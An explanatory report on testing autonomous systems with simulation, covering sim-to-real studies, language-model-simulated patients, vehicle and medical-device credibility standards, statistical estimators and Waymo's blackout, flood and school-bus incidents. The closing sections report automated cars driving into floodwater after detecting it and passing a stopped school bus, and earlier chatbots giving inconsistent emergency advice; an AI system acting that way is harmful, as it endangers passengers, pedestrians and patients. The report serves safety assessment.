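Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, reported one of the few direct tests of whether failures in simulation also happen in reality. They simulated a self-driving car encountering a crossing pedestrian, then repeated some of the safe and unsafe scenarios with a real car on a California test track. The real car behaved unsafely in 62.5 per cent of the tests of scenarios that had been unsafe in simulation, and safely in 93.3 per cent of the tests of those that had been safe.

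Simulation was clearly useful for choosing track tests, because scenarios that failed in simulation were about nine times as likely to fail on the track as those that passed. But 6.7 per cent of the scenarios that passed in simulation failed on the track, which is a serious problem if most simulated runs pass. Suppose 20 of 1,000 simulated scenarios are unsafe and the same failure rates apply. About 12 of those 20 would fail on the track, but so would about 65 of the 980 that passed, so the simulator would have missed more than four-fifths of the real failures. That is probably too pessimistic for ordinary driving, because all the tests involved a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. Both failure rates are also uncertain because there were few track runs.

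Engineers can also start from a real run. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, describes a program that recreates a real drone flight in simulation from its log, then changes the scene to make the flight more difficult. The first simulated flight can therefore be compared with the real one, but the harder flights can't be compared with real ones until someone flies them.

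ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, evaluated an adapted version of the method for six months. The tests exposed weaknesses in the robot's software that manual testing had missed, and the company made the method a required check before each release. This is good evidence that the method finds defects. To measure false alarms, engineers would also have to try to reproduce a random sample of the simulated failures on the real robot.

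### Patients played by a language model

The patient may be the hardest thing to simulate in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

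The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they would normally use at home. Each person imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a human user. In a third test, they ran 300 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o replaced the human users. They instructed it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and consult one of the three models.

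| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. A developer who had tested only with simulated patients would have expected much better results.

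The simulation also failed to predict which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on the level of care, depending on the model. For naming conditions, Bean and colleagues found no relationship between simulated and human scores. Developers therefore could not have corrected the simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

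GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7 per cent of cases when it received the whole scenario, but in only 65.7 per cent of its conversations with people. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, people began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the answers they got.

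More information was lost after the models replied. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they were not much better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

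Simulated patients behaved much more uniformly than real ones. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. The instruction to have no medical knowledge probably had a limited effect. GPT-4o could identify the conditions very well by itself, so it may have known which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to accept, while real patients often don't.

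The models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but leave open whether people using them would do better. The participants were healthy people reading a description, without the fear or pain of a real emergency. The study compares one simulation with a more realistic one, and a trial with actual patients could produce results that differ from both.

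Standard exam questions were no better as a substitute for testing with real users. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions matching the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while people using it scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. The researchers recommend testing with a varied group of real users before releasing such a system to the public.

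### What assessors require for driving

Approval authorities rarely have the time or equipment to repeat a developer's tests, so they ask for a credibility assessment, a documented judgement of whether a simulator can be trusted for a stated purpose.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers the approval of fully automated vehicles that work in a fixed area, on a fixed route or in a car park. Manufacturers have to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, including in "critical scenarios" that may be extremely unlikely. The regulation therefore sets criteria for judging results from a "virtual toolchain" (the simulator and its supporting software). As adopted in 2022, it requires evidence about what the simulator can do, how accurately it matches real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's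 operating limits.

The United Nations forum that sets international vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they include a shared method for validating vehicles. One text is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the starting date. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the regulation will apply in every participating country that has not objected or opted out. The other text is a global technical regulation. The proposal for it, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines simulation, track tests and road tests with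 monitoring of vehicles in use.

The new rules give assessors considerable discretion. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and later monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. An amendment proposed in June would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Officials have also drafted guidance that covers simulation credibility. Further work on it is due in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

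Similar requirements apply to less ambitious systems. UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, has an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains. Officials are now considering simulated tests for other vehicle rules. However, GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that a workshop in May still had to settle how to treat uncertainty, safety margins and credibility levels, which determine whether a simulator passes.

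### Spacecraft and medical devices

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, engineers had used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of insulating foam that struck the wing at launch. The accident investigation board estimated that the foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces used to validate the program. Crater predicted deep damage to the heat-resistant tiles, but engineers discounted the result because the program had overestimated damage from small debris. They had no evidence that it would also overestimate damage from such a large piece.

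Under the standard, engineers rate several aspects of a simulation from 0 to 4, including validation, the quality of the input data and the treatment of uncertainty. In the 2008 version, a simulation gets 4 for validation if its results agree with data from the real system in its real environment, 3 if they agree with experiments on the problem of interest, and 2 if they agree with experiments or another simulation on simpler problems. Results with a low rating can still be used, but the decision-maker has to see the rating, along with a warning if engineers used the simulation outside its limits.

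ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers computer models of medical devices. Developers first define the question and the model's exact role in answering it. They then judge the "model risk", which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence for the model has to be. For example, a manufacturer might use a model to predict whether a heart stent will crack within ten years. If laboratory tests also flex real stents through ten years' worth of heartbeats, the decision relies less on the model, so the model needs less evidence.

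In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance that builds on this approach. It accepts several kinds of evidence, including laboratory experiments, measurements in living subjects and comparisons with data from a patient population. The guidance covers models based on physics or known biological mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, so it would not cover a patient simulated by a language model.

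### When real data are missing

All of these frameworks allow some use of simulation where nobody has real data, but they handle the gap differently.

| Framework | What the developer has to do without real data |
|---|---|
| EU and UN driving rules | Document the simulator's limits and justify using it beyond the conditions tested in reality |
| NASA-STD-7009 | Accept a lower validation rating and report it to the decision-maker |
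| ASME V&V 40 | Validate against the closest available case, and argue that the result applies to the actual use |
| FDA guidance | Offer other kinds of evidence and explain why they are sufficient for the model's role |

For driving, Lambertenghi and colleagues cite UN guidelines that require extrapolation to be justified. They also describe a protocol from Euro NCAP, a European car-safety organisation, that checks simulated results against physical tests but lets developers assume perfect perception in some tests. A good result under that assumption can support a claim about braking or steering, but not about whether the car would see a pedestrian in fog.

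V&V 40 is the most useful of these for rare accidents because it requires developers to consider how much depends on the simulator. For a reactor accident that has never happened, the decision may rest almost entirely on simulation and a mistake could be disastrous, so the standard demands the strongest evidence where the least exists. Developers can test parts of the accident separately, such as flow through a cracked pipe in a laboratory. They can also cite a second simulation, but this only helps if its errors differ from those of the first. Adding a protective system that doesn't depend on the learned one reduces how much rests on the simulation.

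Learned simulators are harder to justify in conditions their training data doesn't cover. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a physics simulator may come with stated conditions in which its equations are valid, whereas a learned one depends on assumptions about its training data and how well it generalises. The paper adds that a world model's value as a test depends partly on how independent it is of the system it tests. If a developer trains both on the same recordings, both may lack the same events.

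### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can learn a lot about a simulator from a few specific questions.

- What decision depends on this simulator, and what would happen if it were wrong? "We use it for validation" is too vague an answer to assess.
- How many paired runs did you make, and how many of the real ones failed? If none failed, the developer can't know how many failures the simulator would miss.
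- Can I see the full table of verdicts, with easy tests and borderline ones counted separately?
- Which real measurements did you use to fit the simulator, and which did you keep for testing it?
- Who set the acceptable error, and did they set it before seeing the results?
- Where in the operating limits do you have no paired runs, and why should the simulator be right there? A good answer names a mechanism and an experiment that tested it.
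- Have you repeated a random sample of simulated passes in reality, as well as the failures? Developers naturally investigate failures, but false confidence can only appear among the passes.
- Did real users take part, or did software play them?
- What has changed in the policy, the sensors or the simulator since the last paired runs, and which of those runs have you repeated?
- Which result would make you stop using this simulator?

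## Estimating the real failure rate from many simulated and few real runs

Simulated runs estimate only the failure rate in the simulator, even if it has passed a credibility assessment. Suppose a developer runs a policy 10,000 times in simulation and 2.0 per cent of the runs fail. The sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points either way. Ten million runs would reduce it to about 0.01 points but wouldn't bring the estimate any closer to the real rate. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and more runs in any one of them would not have shown which was right.

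### Correcting the simulated rate

A few hundred paired runs can correct the simulated rate. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and it combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Astronomers can use it to count spiral galaxies, for example, when software has classified all the images and people have checked a few. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots and called the result SureSim. Their basic estimate of the real failure rate is

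p̂ = (1/N) Σ S_j + (1/n) Σ (R_i − S_i)

S is 1 if a simulated run fails and 0 if it passes, and R is defined the same way for a real run. The first sum covers N runs done only in simulation, and the second covers n paired runs.

On average, the first term equals the simulator's failure rate, and the second equals the real rate minus the simulator's. The simulator's rate cancels, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly wrong.

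Suppose the developer adds 200 paired runs to the 10,000 simulated ones, with these results:

| | Real run passes | Real run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated run passes | 190 | 5 |
| Simulated run fails | 1 | 4 |

Nine of the 200 runs fail in reality and five fail in simulation, so the average difference is 4/200, or 2.0 percentage points. Adding this to the uncorrected estimate of 2.0 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 4.0 per cent.

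The uncertainty depends on how much the difference R − S varies between pairs. It is +1 in five pairs, −1 in one and 0 in the other 194, which gives a variance of 6/200 − 0.02² = 0.0296. The simulated results have a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(0.0296/200 + 0.0196/10,000) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 points either way. The 200 real runs alone would give 4.5 per cent, plus or minus 2.9 points. A developer would need about 287 real runs to get a margin of 2.4 points without the simulator, so simulation has replaced about 87 of them. A million more simulated runs would narrow the margin by less than 0.02 points, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs. Both margins are approximate, since they rely on a normal distribution and only nine real runs failed.

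### Drawing the pairs from the right population

The simulator's rate cancels only if the paired scenarios and the simulated ones come from the same population. That population also has to be the one the system will face in deployment, or the estimate will be of the failure rate under different conditions.

For example, suppose the simulator gives an overall failure rate of 2.0 per cent, but understates the real rate by 1 point in daylight and by 11 points at night. If 10 per cent of real driving is at night, the right correction is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.0 points, which gives an estimate of 4.0 per cent. If the developer carries out half of the paired runs at night because those are more interesting, the average correction becomes 6.0 points and the estimate becomes 8.0 per cent. If all the pairs are in daylight, the correction is 1 point and the estimate is 3.0 per cent.

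Engineers often have good reasons to test difficult cases more heavily. They can do this and still estimate the real failure rate if they record how likely each scenario was to be chosen and weight the results accordingly, as in importance sampling. Weighting can't correct for conditions they never tested, such as operation at night.

SureSim's experiments met the assumption only approximately. The real tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The team removed simulated objects that were unlike any of the real ones, but any remaining difference between the two collections could bias the estimate, and the statistical guarantee doesn't cover that bias.

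### How much a simulator helps

The saving depends on whether the simulator predicts which individual runs will fail. In the example, nine real failures and five simulated ones always give a corrected estimate of 4.0 per cent, but the margin depends on how many of the simulated failures occur in the same scenarios as real ones.

| Scenarios that fail both times | Fail only in reality | Fail only in simulation | Margin |
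|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | ±2.0 points |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | ±2.4 points |
| 0 | 9 | 5 | ±3.7 points |

With no overlap, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the real runs alone, even though the simulator's overall failure rate is unchanged.

A developer can limit this loss by multiplying the simulated results by a factor that shrinks towards zero when they predict poorly. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that the best factor gives the estimate a variance of

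(1/n) × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)] × Var(R)

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 saves 25 per cent of the real runs and a correlation of 0.9 saves 81 per cent. The correlation in the example is about 0.58, and the best factor reduces the margin only from 2.40 to 2.35 points.

Badithela and colleagues took a robot arm trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested it with other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25 per cent. For π₀, a general-purpose robot model, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20 per cent.

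When the team left out the hardest of π₀'s four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. The simulator had apparently predicted that one position was hard, but not which objects the robot would fail to move from the other three. A correlation measured on a mixture of easy and hard tests may therefore be a poor measure of how well simulation predicts the tests that matter. Repeating each simulated run from slightly different starting positions and averaging the results, as the team did, takes little extra work and reduces the effect of a chance slip in simulation.

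In its most impressive result, Sim2Val used 138 paired driving runs at intersections and 781 further simulated ones to estimate the average closest distance to another vehicle as precisely as 807 real runs would have allowed. The simulator had reconstructed the same recorded drives, and the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995. But the average closest distance is much easier to estimate than a crash rate, because every run provides a measurement. On a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07, and the simulated runs barely reduced the number of real runs needed. Training a network to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, but it used up 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance of the estimate fell by only about 6 per cent.

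Pairing is sometimes impractical, for example when nobody can measure exactly where the real objects were. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to predict a test's result from a description or picture of the scenario. The network can learn from simulations, older versions of the policy or tests in another country. The developer applies the network to many scenarios from the place of deployment and corrects the average prediction with a few real tests there. The largest reported reduction in variance was 38.4 per cent, but in that experiment a detailed simulation stood in for reality. In another driving experiment, tests from the United States reduced the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15 to 20 per cent.

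*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also uses SureSim's type of estimate for delicate robot manipulation, with simulated scenes reconstructed in three dimensions from real ones.

### Failures too rare to appear in the pairs

Suppose that a policy fails in 10 of 10 million simulated runs. It is also tested in 200 pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and never fails. Every difference within a pair is zero, so the formula gives a failure rate of one in a million, plus or minus about 0.6 in a million. This range is too narrow, because the result rests on the assumption that real and simulated outcomes never differ, and 200 pairs are too few to show that. By the rule of three, 200 real runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent, which is 15,000 times the estimate.

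The developer would need about 3 million failure-free real runs to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Paired runs can help with rare accidents in a more limited way, if engineers can stage the hazard safely. For example, they could measure how often a dangerous cut-in leads to a crash, then multiply that rate by how often such cut-ins happen in real driving. Like the earlier importance-sampling estimate, the result would cover only crashes from that cause.

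### Betting on the real results

A 95 per cent interval should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, but the usual formulas guarantee this only for large samples. In a test between two simulators, Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from Sim2Val's method could contain the true value less often as they added simulated runs. SureSim avoids this with a procedure based on imaginary bets.

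To test whether the failure rate could be 10 per cent, a program might start with 1 unit of money and bet that each real run will pass. It gains 10 per cent of its money after a pass and loses 90 per cent after a failure. If the failure rate is 10 per cent, the bet is fair, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. By a theorem of the mathematician Jean Ville, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. After 32 passes in a row, the program has about 21 units, so the developer can reject a failure rate of 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The program tests every possible rate this way, and the rates it can't reject form the interval. The developer can check the interval after each run and stop at any time.

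Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, proposed using simulators to choose the bets. They argued that even a wrong simulator can help if its predictions are informative, but their method gave an estimate without an interval. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, added the interval. Before each real run, their program uses predictions from many simulators and gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far. Only real results change the amount of money, so bad simulators make the interval wider but not invalid. Real runs do not have to be paired with simulated ones.

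In tests, the method's intervals were about 52 per cent narrower on average than those of nine other methods, and about 32 per cent narrower with 30 or fewer real runs. However, for a humanoid robot, three physics simulations did about as well overall as large sets of artificial probability distributions unrelated to the robot. Much of the gain may therefore come from the betting procedure rather than from what the simulators contain.

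### Certifying a new policy before it runs

All of these methods need real runs of the policy under test, which may be too dangerous. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a method called Dejavu that avoids such runs but requires a safe policy already in use. Developers train a replacement in simulation, then use real recordings of the current policy to estimate how the replacement would perform.

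Each recorded run gets a weight according to how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to act that way:

w = Π_t [π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)]

where a_t is the action taken in state s_t. If the old policy brakes gently half the time and the new one does so 60 per cent of the time, each gentle braking multiplies the weight by 1.2. Ten in a row give a weight of about 6.2. When the policies differ a lot, a few runs with huge weights dominate the estimate, so the developers train the new policy to stay close to the old one and cap the weights.

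Dejavu uses the betting procedure to calculate an upper bound on the new policy's expected cost in the real environment, and it approves the policy only if this bound is below a chosen limit. The cost might be 1 for every second spent in a forbidden area, with later costs counting slightly less. "Lifetime validity" means that the safety guarantee covers every policy ever deployed. The experiments allowed a 2.5 per cent chance that the initial policy was unsafe and a 7.5 per cent chance, shared among all later tests, of ever approving an unsafe replacement.

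The simulator's quality doesn't affect this guarantee, but it can affect the amount of real data needed. Let s be the slack, roughly the difference between the cost limit and the new policy's real cost. The number of recorded runs needed grows with the larger of

1 + σ²/s² and Γ/s

where σ² is the variance of the weighted cost, and Γ is roughly the difference between the largest possible weighted cost and the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and a policy has a cost of 4 in simulation. If the simulator is right, the slack is 1. If the real cost is 4.5, the slack is 0.5 and the test needs between about two and four times as much data. If the real cost is above 5, no amount of data should get the policy approved, except by a statistical error. A larger reality gap therefore raises the data requirement when the simulator is too optimistic.

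Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a simulated running robot, a simulated navigation task and a small grid game. The "real" environment was also a simulator, with changes such as making the motors 10 to 30 per cent stronger. Dejavu met its safety target in all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods. On the running robot it used an average of 9.6 million steps of "real" data, which would take about 11 days of continuous operation at ten steps a second.

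These tests support the mathematics but don't show that the method works on a physical machine. They also violated the method's assumption that the weights never reach the cap. Capping discards some of the cost and makes a policy look safer than it is. On average, the capped weights retained 80 per cent of their proper total on the running robot, 92 per cent in the navigation task and 98 per cent in the grid game. The guarantee also assumes that the real environment stays the same, so wear or a change of season could invalidate it.

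### Starting from a prior belief

A Bayesian analysis can use simulation even when no real run has failed. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the analyst believes about the failure rate p before seeing the real data. After n real runs without a failure, the updated distribution is

updated belief in p ∝ prior belief in p × (1 − p)^n

Simulation can inform the prior. Suppose an analyst starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then sees no failures in a million simulated runs or in 10,000 subsequent real ones. The table shows how the 95 per cent upper bound on the real failure rate depends on how much weight the analyst gives a simulated run relative to a real one.

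| Simulated runs counted as one real run | Upper bound on the real failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a million |
| 100 | 150 in a million |
| 1,000 | 273 in a million |
| Simulation ignored | 300 in a million |

Critics of this approach object that the prior largely determines the conclusion. With a million simulated runs and 10,000 real ones, counting each simulated run as a real run gives almost the same bound as leaving out the real runs. The simulated runs barely affect the bound if 1,000 of them count as one real run. Simulator results alone can't settle how much weight to give simulated runs, because that depends on how far the simulator can be trusted.

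The analyst can make the assumption easier to examine by assigning a probability to the simulator having missed a failure mechanism. Suppose the simulator has a 90 per cent chance of being right, with a failure rate of one in a million, and a 10 per cent chance of missing a mechanism that makes the rate much higher. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 real runs without a failure reduce the probability of a missing mechanism from 10 per cent to about 5 in a million. With a higher rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability falls to about 4 per cent, and with 1 in 100,000, only to about 9 per cent. Failure-free operation is therefore good evidence against unknown faults that cause frequent failures, but very weak evidence against those that rarely do.

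The objection is correct for the very low failure rates that safety engineers usually need to show. A Bayesian estimate can still help an organisation decide whether to continue a cautious trial, provided the organisation publishes the prior and shows how the estimate changes under more pessimistic priors. It shouldn't present the estimate to a regulator as a measured failure rate.

### Which claims each method supports

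Except for the Bayesian analysis, which can estimate other quantities just as easily, these methods estimate averages. An average can hide a rare condition in which the policy always fails. Developers can make a separate estimate for a condition such as fog, but then they need enough real runs in fog. Sim2Val and X4Val leave estimating the worst outcomes to future work.

| Method | Claim it can support | Main condition |
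|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | The policy fails at this rate in this simulator | None, but the claim doesn't extend to reality |
| SureSim's corrected estimate | The average real result is within this range | Paired and simulated scenarios both represent deployment |
| Betting with simulators | The average real result is within this range, whenever testing stops | Independent real runs that represent deployment |
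| Paired tests of a staged hazard | Crashes from this hazard happen at about this rate | The hazard's real frequency is known |
| Dejavu | A new policy's average real cost is below the limit | Real data from a safe policy that acts similarly |
| Bayesian analysis | Anyone who accepts this prior should now believe this about the failure rate | Independent reasons to accept the prior |

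## Operating limits, detection of unfamiliar conditions and the robotaxi record

An estimated failure rate applies only to the conditions that engineers sampled. They need other safeguards for unprecedented conditions, meaning real situations of a kind, combination or scale absent from both the records and the simulated training data. They can keep the system out of places they haven't tested and release it gradually. They can also design it to detect unfamiliar conditions, fall back on a simple action and request help from a person. The recall filings of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show how these safeguards have worked on public roads.

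### Operating limits

Waymo classifies its software as Level 4 on a standard scale of driving automation. A Level 4 system does all the driving, but only in certain areas or conditions, and nobody has to take over when something fails (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The safety case therefore depends heavily on which areas and conditions the developer allows.

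A good operating limit is one that the system or its operators can check in time. A rule against entering water deeper than 20 centimetres is of little use if the sensors can't measure depth. Keeping cars off certain low-lying roads during a flood warning is easier to check, although it also closes those roads to them on many days when the roads stay dry. If a road can flood 10 minutes after the first warning and a car on it needs 15 minutes to reach a safe place, the car has to stay off that road whenever heavy rain is likely.

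Operating limits can't exclude everything unfamiliar, because new kinds of vehicle keep appearing on approved roads. The Good–Turing estimate can suggest how often something new will turn up, but not what it will be.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A detector compares live data with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. One common method turns each input into a list of numbers z and measures its distance from the training average μ:

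D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the numbers usually vary and how closely they move together. A car's brake pressure and deceleration normally rise together, say with a correlation of 0.9. In hard braking on a dry road, both might be 1.5 standard deviations above average, which gives a D² of about 2.4. On ice, the pressure might be 1.5 standard deviations above average and the deceleration 1.5 below. Neither value is unusual by itself, but D² is 45. If the two quantities are normally distributed, D² exceeds 9.2 in only 1 per cent of ordinary readings, so a threshold of 9.2 will detect the ice with a 1 per cent rate of false alarms.

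Simulated training data complicate the detection of unfamiliar conditions. Real camera images always differ slightly from simulated ones, so a detector fitted only to simulated images may raise an alarm on every street. Engineers can instead set the alarm threshold using real recordings of ordinary driving. Even then, the detector may flag unfamiliar situations that are safe and miss ordinary-looking ones in which the driving policy fails.

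Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose that one trip in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 99 per cent of unfamiliar trips but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In a million trips it catches 99 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, or about 100 for each true one. In general, the chance that an alarm is true is

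hu / [hu + f(1 − u)]

where u is the share of unfamiliar trips, h is the share of them that the detector catches and f is the false-alarm rate. Here it is just under 1 per cent. Raising h to 100 per cent would hardly change it. For half of the alarms to be true, f would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

That requirement applies to a whole trip. A detector that checks the data once a second makes 1,200 checks in a 20-minute trip. If the checks are independent, it can raise a false alarm in at most about one of every 119,000 checks to keep false alarms to 1 per cent of trips.

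How disruptive a false alarm is depends on what the car does next. If each alarm makes the car slow down for 10 seconds, 100 false alarms cause about 17 minutes of slow driving. If each one makes the car stop for two minutes and wait for a person, they cause more than three hours of waiting, and the person gets used to false alarms.

### Fallbacks and remote help

A fallback is an action that the system takes when it can't continue safely. A reactor can shut down, and a treatment program can refer the patient to a doctor. A car usually stops, and engineers call the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". The fallback should be simple enough to test thoroughly, and it shouldn't rely on the component that has failed.

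Stopping is not always safe, because a stationary car in a freeway lane is a hazard. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3, a lower level of automation.

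Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car. Unlike in remote driving, the software still controls the car. Remote assistance works well for questions that a person can answer from the camera images, such as whether a lane is closed. But it adds a delay and requires a working data connection, enough staff and correct answers.

### Releasing in stages

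Developers can release software to more cars and places gradually to limit the harm from faults they have missed. Waymo's expansion process includes trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

An early stage is likely to reveal only frequent faults. If a fault causes an incident once in M miles on average, the chance of seeing at least one incident in m miles is

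1 − e^(−m/M)

A stage of 100,000 miles has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing a fault that causes one incident per million miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would have about two such incidents every week. The time of year also matters, because a stage that runs in July will meet very few school buses. A small stage can't show what happens when a thousand cars need help at once.

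### The San Francisco blackout

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request to a person to confirm this choice. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

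The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. Tests of one car at a time could easily have missed the problem. Suppose that 1,000 cars share ten remote agents, who take 30 seconds per request and so can answer 1,200 an hour. If each car normally makes one request every two hours, the agents receive 500 an hour. If each moving car makes three requests an hour in a blackout, the agents receive 3,000 an hour at first, and a queue forms. It grows until about 600 cars are waiting, because the 400 still moving then make only 1,200 requests an hour. Each car then waits about half an hour for an answer. In a test with one car and one agent, each request would take 30 seconds, no matter how many dark signals the car crossed.

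With 10,000 trips a day, the detector in the earlier example normally raises about 100 alarms, nearly all of them false. If a blackout makes a third of the trips unfamiliar, the detector raises nearly 3,400 alarms, and because almost all of them are true, a more accurate detector would not help the staff who have to answer them.

Smith also observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers may have had to free particular cars before the rest could move. That is hard to manage if the company's system treats each car as independent. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had suggested three possible causes: a loss of wireless communication, cars rejecting advice, and poor management of too many requests. Waymo's account supports the last, though it does not rule out the others.

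Waymo's remedy is to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check from some crossings. Waymo's account does not give the number of requests, the number of agents or the length of the delays. Power cuts are foreseeable. According to Smith, about a year earlier an advisory committee of the US Department of Transportation had recommended scenario planning for emergencies.

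### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, says that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The perception system had detected enough to justify stopping, but the software kept the car moving.

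Two months earlier, Waymo had published its simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac, but this is not evidence that its engineers had trained or tested the cars on floods. A cul-de-sac is also a slow street, while the recall concerns faster roads, where the cars might "slow but not stop". The filing gives no reason why the type of road mattered.

Waymo narrowed its operating limits the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so a recent update probably did not cause the fault.

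A restriction like this can take effect within hours, while a change to the driving software needs testing first. But it protects the cars only where someone has correctly predicted a flood, and a burst water main can flood a street in dry weather. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required the company to file an amended report.

### School buses

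US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights and extending its stop arm. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one while children were getting off. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

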